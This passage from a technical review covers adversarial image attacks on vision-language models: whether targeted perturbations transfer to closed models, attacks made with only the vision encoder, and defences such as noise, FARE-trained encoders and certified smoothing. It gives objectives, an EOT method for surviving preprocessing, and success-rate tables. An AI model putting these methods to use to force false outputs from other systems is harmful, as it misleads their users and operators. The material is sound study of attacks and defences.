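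The test favoured the attacker. The objective set no limit on pixel changes, and the images started as plain black or random noise instead of photographs. Bailey and colleagues also ran the training with several learning rates and reported the run with the lowest final loss on BLIP-2, a choice an attacker without BLIP-2's weights couldn't have made.

During training, the loss on BLIP-2 fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4, which Bailey and colleagues take as a hint that larger ensembles might transfer better. These figures are almost certainly averages per token. If they were sums over the whole sentence, BLIP-2 would have given an unprompted sentence containing a web address a probability of $e^{-5}$, or 0.7 per cent, before the training had any effect, which is far too high to be plausible.

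If the figures are averages, they are still far from an exact match. A loss of 3 per token corresponds to a typical probability of 5 per cent for each target token, and a loss of 4 to about 2 per cent. A 15-token sentence would then have a total loss between 45 and 60, and sampling would produce it at best once in about $3\times10^{19}$ attempts. To guarantee the sentence under greedy decoding, the total loss has to fall below ln 2. That is 0.046 per token, about 1/65 of the lowest per-token loss reached.

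Greedy decoding can succeed with a loss above that threshold, but it is very unlikely to here. At least one target token must have a loss at or above the average, which means a probability of 5 per cent or less. That token could rank first only if no other token in the vocabulary had a probability above 5 per cent.

The loss may have fallen only because the image made BLIP-2 more likely to write full sentences of any kind, instead of its usual short captions, and not this particular sentence. Measuring the loss on an unrelated sentence of the same length would have tested this.

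VMA's results say nothing about transfer, because Wang and colleagues computed the gradients on the same models they attacked.

### How similar the models have to be

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used larger ensembles, of up to eight models, and more than 40 open VLMs in all. Their images were meant to make models comply with requests they would normally refuse, and Claude 3 Opus scored the answers, so the results don't measure whether a model produced an exact sentence. But the objective was the usual teacher-forced loss, summed over many prompts with a chosen answer for each. The models are now old, but the study is still the broadest test of whether images optimised in this way transfer.

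An adversarial image trained on one model always worked on that model, usually within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on any other, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model. Images trained on eight models worked on all eight and on none outside the group.

Training an image on eight models took about as many steps as training one on a single model. The optimiser probably fitted a separate solution for each model into the same image, since finding a weakness common to all eight ought to be harder. If so, nothing pushes the optimiser towards a common weakness, and training on the eight would not help the image work on a ninth.

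Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for the point at which transfer begins by testing nearly identical models. The attacked model scored about 87.5 per cent. Three others had started from the same weights but were trained on extra data, and the image raised their scores from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60. The effect faded when the attacked model itself was trained for longer. After three passes through the data instead of one, it scored about 40 per cent, compared with 30 without an attack.

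When the ensemble contained eight near-copies of a model, the attack had close to its maximum effect on a ninth near-copy. Even with this ensemble, it had no effect on a model with the same starting weights but a different training recipe.

An outside attacker is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a closed flagship model. But if a product runs on a lightly fine-tuned open model, anyone can download the original and fine-tune more versions of it. Schaeffer and colleagues report that their own serious attempts at transfer attacks largely failed, but they are careful not to claim that such attacks are impossible.

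### Making a closed model see something else

Semantic targeting avoids the language model altogether. Suppose the attacker wants the park bench photograph to pass for a departure board. They take a real picture of a departure board, $x_{\text{target}}$, and a published vision encoder $\phi$, usually a version of CLIP, as a substitute for the closed model's own. They then minimise

$$1-\cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),\,\phi(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

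which falls as the two pictures' vectors come to point the same way. With several substitute encoders, the attacker averages the losses. If the closed model's encoder has learned similar features, it should see a departure board as well. No word of the answer appears in the loss, so the model describes the board in its own terms.

*DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on several fairly recent models. In its method, a small language model and an image generator turn a written description of the target into a perturbation. The generator does not use the source picture, so the same perturbation can be added to any photograph. The paper compares this method with M-Attack, which optimises each picture separately, and with AttackVLM, the 2023 family of methods that includes MF-ii. The tests used 100 images and a budget of 16/255. Each cell gives the success rate, with the average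 similarity to the target in brackets.

| | AttackVLM, two encoders | M-Attack, one encoder | M-Attack, two encoders | DarkLLM, larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% (0.02) | 65% (0.31) | 86% (0.47) | 67.7% (0.28) |
| GPT-4.1 | 3% (0.01) | 66% (0.31) | 89% (0.51) | 64.6% (0.27) |
| GPT-5-mini | 3% (0.01) | 34% (0.16) | 63% (0.29) | 58.6% (0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% (0.02) | 53% (0.25) | 77% (0.38) | 63.6% (0.25) |
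| Gemini 3 Flash | 2% (0.01) | 42% (0.17) | 69% (0.32) | 60.6% (0.23) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3% (0.02) | 52% (0.28) | 87% (0.47) | 64.7% (0.29) |

The paper groups Qwen3-VL-8B with the commercial models, although the model's weights are public. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the rates may differ for current ones.

Ensembles clearly help with this kind of attack. On GPT-5-mini, M-Attack succeeded on 34 per cent of images using only the larger encoder and 26 per cent using only the smaller one. Attacking both together succeeded on 63 per cent, slightly more than the 60 per cent that the separate attacks would cover if they succeeded on entirely different images. That margin is too small to prove anything, but the pattern is the opposite of what Schaeffer and colleagues found.

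The success rates need to be read alongside the similarity scores, because a success can mean only that two captions share a general theme. The closed model captions both the altered image and the target picture, and a judge rates their similarity from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.3 counts as a success. The judge is instructed to give scores between 0.3 and 0.5 to captions with the same general theme but different descriptions, and not to penalise differences in phrasing.

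The two numbers in each cell also limit how high the successful attacks could have scored on average. If 67.7 per cent of attacks succeeded and the average over all attacks was 0.28, the successful ones averaged at most 0.28/0.677, or about 0.41, and less if any failures scored above zero. The same calculation gives at most 0.45 for DarkLLM on any of the six models. For M-Attack with two encoders, it gives about 0.55 on GPT-4o and 0.46 on GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. A typical successful attack therefore produces a description on the right theme that falls some way short of a paraphrase.

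A stricter judge lowers the measured success rates. The SGHA-Attack paper by Wang and colleagues reports a 47 per cent success rate for M-Attack on GPT-4o, while Sun and colleagues report 86 per cent at the same budget. The two tests also used different images and encoders, but the stricter criterion probably explains much of the gap.

SGHA-Attack did better. It generates several pictures of the target caption and matches the adversarial image to a weighted mixture of them, both at several depths of the encoder and at its output. The attack used three CLIP encoders and was tested on 100 pairs of images and captions. The table shows how often it hit the target and, in brackets, how often it merely fooled the model.

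| | 8/255, 100 steps | 16/255, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% (61%) | 79% (97%) |
| Gemini 2.0 | 8% (37%) | 67% (89%) |
| Claude 3.5 | 3% (25%) | 26% (67%) |

The attack with the larger budget also ran for three times as many steps, so the improvement isn't due to the budget alone. At 16/255 the changes may also be visible, at least to the model. Claude 3.5 described one altered image as a stylised or glitchy digital rendering.

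The paper prints three target captions next to the models' answers. For "A man flies his kite in a grassy park", Gemini 2.0 described a person preparing or launching a kite, probably in a grassy field. For a caption about a baseball player about to throw a pitch, GPT-4o described a player in the act of pitching, likely in uniform. All three answers have the right subject, but none contains the target caption, so each would fail under exact match or containment.

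### Knowing only the vision encoder

An attacker who has only the vision encoder's weights can compute exactly how changing a pixel affects the encoder's output, but not how that output affects the probability of a word.

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* tests this case on four open models. The attack ran for 50 steps on each of 1,000 randomly matched pairs of pictures, and a small language model judged whether the answer had the same main idea as a description of the target picture. The budgets correspond to roughly 13/255, 26/255 and 51/255. The last column gives results for a separate attack that only had to make the description wrong.

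| | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.10 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

Quadrupling the budget made little difference except on Qwen2.5-VL, so something else must be limiting the attack. Fifty steps may be too few. The attack may also match vectors that are not quite the ones the language model uses, because some models expose intermediate layers and others only a final output, as the paper notes. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* found that the choice of which encoder layer to match mattered a great deal on Qwen3-VL.

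The main advantage of attacking through the encoder is that it takes less computation, because the encoder holds between 1.6 and 18 per cent of the parameters in these models. On Qwen2.5-VL, an attack through the encoder took about 100 seconds, whereas one through the whole model had not succeeded after more than 20 minutes. The paper also points out that one encoder can serve models of very different sizes, such as the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. It reports tests on only the smaller version and leaves transfer between architectures to future work.

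Knowing the victim's encoder seems to help the attack a lot. In the SGHA-Attack paper, the settings for tests on open models depend on the encoder type, which suggests that the substitute encoder was the same type as the victim's. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, the attack hit the target on 89 to 96 per cent of images for five of the open models, and on 73 per cent for LLaVA-NeXT. With the same budget and number of steps, it succeeded on only 3 to 20 per cent for the closed models. Closed models differ in other ways too, so the encoder may not explain the whole gap.

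How well the deception holds up under further questions also depends on which CLIP vectors the attacker matches. CLIP produces one vector for the whole picture and one for each patch, and many attacks match only the whole-picture vector. *Replace-then-Perturb* (Jang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) shows the drawback with a photograph of books, toy blocks and an apple that the attacker wants to pass off as a baseball. Matching the whole-picture vector makes the model report a baseball, but its answers to further questions about the scene no longer make sense, because the target did not include the books and blocks. The paper's method instead cuts the apple out of the photograph, has an image generator paint a baseball in the gap, and matches the patch vectors of the edited picture, which gives the attacker quite fine control over what the model sees.

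### Why content transfers better than wording

The clearest evidence comes from BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which use the same kind of vision encoder but different connectors and language models. SGHA-Attack hit its target on about 95 per cent of images on all three. Bailey and colleagues' jointly trained image worked 80.6 per cent of the time on InstructBLIP and never on BLIP-2. Changing the connector and language model therefore hardly affected an attack that makes a model describe a false picture, but it was enough to stop one that forces a chosen sentence.

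The results for the near-copies in Schaeffer and colleagues' study support this. As the paper describes them, the two training recipes adjust only the connecting part and the language model, so the encoder should have produced identical vectors for the adversarial image in both models. The image still did not transfer between them.

A plausible explanation is that every VLM learns to turn ordinary visual features into suitable words. If a picture has the features of a kite, any competent model will mention a kite. An image that forces an unrelated sentence probably relies on vectors that no ordinary picture would produce, and models aren't trained to react to such vectors in the same way. Models may also split the sentence into different tokens, in which case the image has to force a different sequence on each.

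Bailey and colleagues similarly argue that semantic attacks change the data in an image, while their own attacks hide instructions in it, so the methods that make semantic attacks transfer can't be applied directly. They tried giving an image the same embedding as a piece of text, but this failed because images and texts occupy separate regions of the embedding space.

Part of the gap could still come from how researchers ran the tests. Exact match is a far stricter criterion than a similarity of 0.3, and it would miss partial successes. But this can't explain the whole gap, because Schaeffer and colleagues used a judge and still found almost no transfer. Bailey and colleagues' Eiffel Tower attack, which required no particular wording, also didn't transfer in informal tests.

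Semantic attacks have also been developed further than attacks that force exact sentences. AttackVLM matches embeddings too, and it reached at most 4 per cent on any model in Sun and colleagues' table. One of M-Attack's main additions is random cropping and resizing during the optimisation, which presumably stops the perturbation from depending on the exact position of each pixel. Bailey and colleagues' objective has no such step. If changes of this kind took semantic attacks from almost nothing to over 60 per cent, they might also improve attacks that force exact sentences, though the results on shared encoders suggest that those attacks face a bigger obstacle.

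### Whether anyone has forced an exact sentence from a closed model

None of these studies shows an attacker forcing an exact output from a model whose weights the attacker doesn't have. Those that attack closed models try to control the content of the answer, and their judges ignore wording, so the success rates don't measure exact matches. In principle, controlling the content can also determine the wording when a question has only one natural answer. If the user asks for the animal in the picture in one word, an image that looks like a cat to the model will probably produce "cat". But a model can nearly always phrase a sentence of several words in more than one way, so controlling the content of a sentence isn't enough to determine its wording.

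The lack of a reported success is fairly weak evidence that these attacks can't work. Bailey and colleagues' 0 per cent success rate comes from a handful of images, one target sentence and three models. If they used 1,000 prompts, as in their main tests, the true rate for the images they tested is very likely below 0.3 per cent, but we can infer little from this about other images or better methods. Attackers who succeed may also have reasons not to publish.

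There is no obvious reason why a closed model would resist an attacker who had its weights, such as an insider or a thief. VMA had high judged success on all four open models in its main test. Without the weights, an attacker could try to estimate gradients from queries, as VLMInferSlow did on small models. Wang and colleagues consider such methods often impractical for large VLMs because of the delay and the cost of the queries. To force a chosen sentence, the attacker would also need the probabilities of particular target tokens, which a service may not return.

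A more informative test could use only open models. Researchers would train an image to force a fixed sentence from a large and varied ensemble, with random cropping, and then try it on a model left out of the training. Besides exact matches, they could report how many target tokens that model ranks first when given the correct preceding tokens. If that number rose steadily as the ensemble grew, exact control of closed models would begin to seem achievable with more effort.

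## Tests against image processing and hardened models

An attacker optimises the pixel values of an adversarial image for a particular set of model weights. Websites often change those values by resizing and compressing uploaded pictures, and a developer can change the weights by switching to a vision encoder trained to resist attacks. Either change may stop the model from writing the target sentence, but this depends heavily on whether the attacker prepared for it.

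### Noise and compression

Rounding pixel values to whole numbers is the mildest processing and matters mainly at the smallest perturbation budgets. Resizing can do more damage because it blends neighbouring pixels. If an attack raises one pixel value by 4 and lowers the next by 4, averaging the two removes the change. JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and stores fine patterns less precisely than broad ones, so a perturbation made of fine patterns loses more than the picture does.

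Bailey and colleagues tested whether their images that force LLaVA to output a fixed sentence still worked after added noise or JPEG compression. They added a random amount between zero and a chosen maximum to each pixel value and checked the answers to a small set of instructions. They also saved the images at a range of JPEG quality settings. Moving patches kept working under heavy noise and strong compression. Images with larger perturbation budgets withstood more noise.

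Bailey and colleagues suggest that the recognisable objects and text in the moving patches make the attack work, since a person can still see them through the noise. Training the patches in random positions probably helped too, as did their size, since the smallest one that worked covered about half of the image.

The noise was never negative, so it also brightened the pictures, and this brightening may have caused some of the failures. More importantly, Bailey and colleagues did not optimise their images to survive either kind of processing, so the tests show how fragile an attack is when it isn't designed to withstand the defence. Future attacks could include the defence in the optimisation. Aichberger and colleagues did something similar when they made pictures that still controlled a computer agent after resizing.

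### Why one weak token can break the sentence

A target token's lead is its score minus the score of its strongest rival. A token with a probability of 0.99 has a lead of at least $\ln(0.99/0.01)\approx 4.6$. A token with a probability of 0.30 also ranks first if its strongest rival is at 0.29, but its lead is only 0.03.

Processing the image shifts all these scores a little. Under greedy decoding, the exact sentence survives only if every target token still scores highest at its step, so the token with the smallest lead can decide the result. If each token independently has a 95 per cent chance of staying in first place, a 15-token target survives 46 per cent of the time and a 52-token target 7 per cent. At 99 per cent per token, the figures are 86 and 59 per cent.

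In practice, token failures are probably correlated. Noise that weakens the perturbation probably lowers many tokens' leads at once, so some noisy copies may produce the whole sentence while others produce none of it. The tokens with the smallest leads are likely to be those where the image has to override the language model, such as the first words about a train when the picture shows a bench. If only the end-of-sequence token loses its lead, the attack fails exact match but still passes containment.

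An attacker can prepare for this by continuing to optimise after greedy decoding first succeeds. The larger the leads, the more processing the image can withstand. If the attacker knows what kind of processing to expect, there is also a more direct method, called expectation over transformation (EOT):

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\mathcal{L}(T(x+\delta))\big],\qquad |\delta_j|\le\varepsilon$$

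Here $T$ is one random draw of the processing, such as one sample of noise, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the teacher-forced loss on the processed image. At each step, the attacker averages the loss over several draws of $T$, much as they would average over several prompts to make one image work for all of them.

### When the attacker expects noise

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested a defence that adds Gaussian or uniform noise to each image before an ordinary LLaVA model receives it. The attacker knew about the defence and used EOT over a range of noise that included the defence's. The noise still raised the model's performance under attack from near zero to a level comparable with hardened models, and had little effect on its performance on unattacked images.

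Measurements of the visual features suggest why. Without noise, the features of an attacked image had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to those of the original picture. Strong noise moved them part of the way back, raising the similarity to 0.71. In a hardened model the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, so noise had much less to correct.

These were untargeted attacks, which only had to make captions and answers worse. An attack that forces an exact sentence should be easier to disrupt, because every token has to be right, but the experiment doesn't measure that. Malik and colleagues also caution that the benefit does not extend to fully adaptive white-box attackers, presumably meaning those who know the exact noise in advance or use much more computation.

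Changing the text prompt helped much less. Malik and colleagues tried putting random characters or sentences before the question and warning the model that the image might be adversarial. Earlier work had reported gains from such changes, but against a weaker attack. Under the stronger attack that Malik and colleagues used, ordinary LLaVA improved only marginally, even though the attacker apparently did not optimise for the altered prompts.

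### Training the encoder to resist

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. At each step, an inner optimisation searches for the most damaging perturbation within a size limit, and an outer optimisation adjusts the model's weights to reduce that damage.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, applied this to the vision encoder alone. Their method, FARE, minimises the following loss over many images:

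$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2$$

The inner attack alters an image $x$ to get the version $z$ whose vector from the new encoder, $\phi$, is furthest from the vector that the original CLIP encoder, $\phi_{\text{orig}}$, gives for $x$. Training then reduces that distance. The new encoder's output for unaltered images also stays close to the original's, so a developer can put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the rest of the model.

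FARE needs no labels. An older method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match images with the names of their ImageNet categories, which can distort features that those categories don't depend on but a VLM may need. Training with FARE took two passes through ImageNet, or about 0.2 per cent of the computation used to train CLIP.

FARE should stop forced sentences in particular, because they probably depend on vectors that no ordinary picture would produce, and it makes such vectors harder to reach with a small perturbation.

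Schlarmann and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5 with six target texts, 25 images for each, and 10,000 steps of APGD. They optimised the attack directly against each encoder and counted it as successful if the output contained the target text. The number after each encoder's name is the perturbation budget used in its training.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Successes at 2/255 | Successes at 4/255 |
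|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 0 of 150 | 5 of 150 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 0 of 150 | 3 of 150 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |

These failures are more convincing because the attack ran for many steps. With only 500 steps it was much less successful, so a short test could have made a weak defence look strong. If the 150 trials were independent, zero successes would make a true success rate above 2 per cent unlikely. But the trials used only 25 images per target, and all six targets were short.

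The abstract of *Robust CLIP* claims that stealthy attacks by third parties "are no longer possible" with the new encoder. This claim is broader than the evidence, because the targeted tests covered only one VLM and perturbations of up to 4/255.

FARE also makes the model somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. With the encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA's CIDEr score for captions on the COCO dataset fell from 115.5 to 102.4, and its accuracy on questions about text in images fell from 37.1 to 27.6 per cent. Reading text depends on small details, and an encoder trained to ignore small changes to pixels may lose some of them. With the encoder trained at 2/255, the declines were smaller, to a CIDEr score of 109.9 and an accuracy of 31.9 per cent.

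### What happens at a larger budget

Malik and colleagues ran 10,000 steps of APGD against each model, with 25 images and three target captions. Ordinary LLaVA produced the target caption nearly every time. FARE partly resisted the targeted attacks at an attack budget of 4/255, but most of them succeeded at 8/255.

Even at 4/255, the model was less robust than in *Robust CLIP*, where none of the 150 attacks succeeded. Malik and colleagues retrained FARE for images of 336 by 336 pixels instead of 224 by 224, and one of their three targets was a four-word request to reset a password. Both differences could have helped the attack.

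FARE keeps its encoder's vectors close to CLIP's so that the rest of the VLM can use them. Malik and colleagues argue that this restricts how robust the encoder can become. They instead took an encoder that other researchers had trained adversarially on a huge collection of images and captions, and trained LLaVA to work with it. In a second version, they also attacked the images, using three PGD steps at 4/255, while training the model to follow instructions. Both versions suppressed the targeted attacks and still described the pictures well.

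The next table shows how much these defences lower scores on unaltered images and how well they resist a strong untargeted attack at 8/255. Caption scores are CIDEr averages over two datasets, and question scores are average accuracies over four.

| | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
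| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| New encoder, ordinary training | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| New encoder, adversarial training | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The new encoder is better than FARE in every column. Most of the gain comes from the encoder, while adversarial training of the rest of the model adds a little robustness and slightly reduces accuracy. The main disadvantage is that a developer has to retrain the VLM instead of replacing one part.

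The encoder has to be robust before this adversarial training starts. When Malik and colleagues applied it to a LLaVA model with the original CLIP encoder, the model's average caption score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its scores under the strong attack were zero. The language model apparently couldn't learn to compensate for features that an attacker could change so easily.

Adding a robust encoder next to an ordinary one doesn't solve the problem either, because the attacker could work through the weaker encoder. At 4/255, a model with one robust encoder had a COCO caption score of 93.2 under attack. When it also used the original CLIP encoder, the score was 18.1, close to the 12.4 for CLIP alone.

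The targeted tests in both studies used faint changes to the whole image. An encoder that resists changes of 4/255 might still be vulnerable to a patch.

### How a weak test flatters a defence

A defence can look almost perfect if researchers test it only with images made for the undefended model. Schlarmann and colleagues made untargeted adversarial images for ordinary LLaVA at 4/255 and gave them to LLaVA with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. The caption score was 105.3, about the same as for unaltered images. When they optimised the images against the FARE model itself, the score dropped to 40.9.

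An attack on the right model can still be too weak. Malik and colleagues first attacked FARE at 8/255 with 100 steps of APGD and one reference answer per image, which left an average caption score of 39.0. They then used several reference answers and attacked the surviving images again with more precise arithmetic, which lowered the score to 13.0, still at 8/255.

For a targeted attack, researchers would also need to choose a number of steps that suits the defence. A hardened encoder may slow the optimiser without blocking the attack, so 10,000 steps, more than enough for the original model, could be too few for the defended one. The loss curve would help show whether the defence had blocked the attack or only slowed it.

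### When the target fails but the answer is still wrong

A targeted attack that fails to force the chosen sentence can still make the model answer incorrectly. *Robust CLIP* shows LLaVA's outputs after some failed attacks of this kind on the TeCoA encoder. In one, the model called a yellow train a yellow bus at a gas station, and in another it described a horse in the snow as a black dog. It had recognised the train and the horse in the unaltered pictures with the same encoder.

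To force a sentence, the attack must move the image's vectors away from those of the real picture and towards vectors that produce the target. An attack that doesn't reach the target can still move them far enough to spoil the description. With the FARE encoder, the printed answers after failed attacks stayed much closer to the normal ones.

Untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer, can do far more damage than targeted ones. At 4/255, none of the 150 targeted attacks on the stronger FARE model succeeded, but untargeted attacks at the same budget cut its COCO caption score from 102.4 to 40.9 and its accuracy on general questions about pictures from 68.3 to 30.5 per cent. Reporting only the targeted success rate would leave out this loss.

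### Paying less attention to function words

Tian and colleagues proposed a different kind of defence in 2025. They noticed that their models were harder to attack when they removed function words, such as "the" and "of", from the text. Their method works in models whose fusion encoder combines image and text through cross-attention. It calculates how strongly the function words connect to the image, then subtracts the result from the normal attention in some early layers.

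The tests covered retrieval and locating objects from a description, not generated text. The attacker had full access to the defended model. In one test, the attacker also hid the function words from the model during optimisation, so that the perturbation would not depend on them. These are the paper's success rates for text-to-image retrieval on the Flickr30k dataset at 4/255.

| | Ordinary attack, no defence | Ordinary attack, defence | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, defence |
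|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 16.1% | 13.7% | 80.9% | 75.8% |
| TCL | 81.1% | 58.6% | 81.6% | 86.2% |
| BLIP | 86.4% | 28.4% | 71.3% | 60.6% |

On BLIP, the defence cut the ordinary attack's success rate by 58 percentage points. But a sensible attacker would use whichever attack works best, and the highest success rate fell by only about 26 points, from 86.4 per cent without the defence to 60.6 per cent with it. On TCL, the best attack did slightly better against the defended model than against the undefended one.

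The defence reduced performance on unaltered images by less than one per cent on average. It is unclear how the defence would affect a forced sentence, because LLaVA has no separate fusion encoder and a model that writes text has to produce function words as well as read them.

Other defences try to clean an image or detect that someone has altered it. One cleaning method, diffusion-based purification, adds noise to the image and then uses an image generator to reconstruct it. Malik and colleagues mention earlier work that applied this to jailbreak images. Tests on jailbreak images measure whether the answer is harmful, so they can't show how often an exact target output would survive purification. An adaptive attacker would include the purifier in the optimisation.

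### What a certificate would have to cover

Bailey and colleagues point out that many defences that later attacks defeated had seemed secure only because they made gradients less useful. Some researchers therefore prefer certified defences, which come with a proof that no perturbation within a certain distance can change the result.

One common method, randomised smoothing, returns the class a model predicts most often across many noisy copies of an image. Its guarantee comes from the theorem that Wang and colleagues used in their argument about VMA.

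This is harder to apply to a whole answer because a model can word the same description in many ways. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, if a classifier predicts one class for 99 per cent of the noisy copies and the runner-up for 1 per cent, the certified radius is 2.33σ. But a model might describe the bench under the tree as "standing", "sitting" or "placed", depending on the copy. If the most common wording appears for 20 per cent of the copies and the next for 15 per cent, the radius is only about 0.10σ.

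A developer could instead smooth each token separately. Suppose the token at step $i$ has a certified radius $R_i$, given the tokens before it. Then the whole answer is certain to stay the same within

$$R_{\text{answer}}=\min_i R_i$$

The first token can't change within this radius, so the second step has the same context as before, and so on to the end. A single uncertain choice between "stands" and "sits" therefore limits the guarantee for the entire answer. The method also takes a lot of computation. A 100-token answer with 1,000 noisy copies at each step needs 100,000 token predictions. Because the probabilities are estimates, each step also has a small chance of error. If every certificate holds with 99.9 per cent confidence, the guarantee for 100 tokens holds with only about 90 per cent confidence.

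The theorem is also hard to apply here because it measures distance as the square root of the summed squared changes, while most attacks in this field limit each pixel value separately. Changing all 338,688 values of a LLaVA-1.5 image by 1/255, the smallest budget in common use, gives a total distance of 2.28. With σ at 0.25, which is already heavy noise on a scale from 0 to 1, even an output that wins 99 per cent of the time has a radius of only 0.58, so the certificate would not cover that change.

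A certificate for one token can still rule out some attacks. If the first token of the answer is certain to remain "A", the model can't output exactly "The train to Oslo leaves at noon." But the certificate doesn't cover later tokens, so the model could still write "A" and then continue with something false, or produce the target later in the answer.
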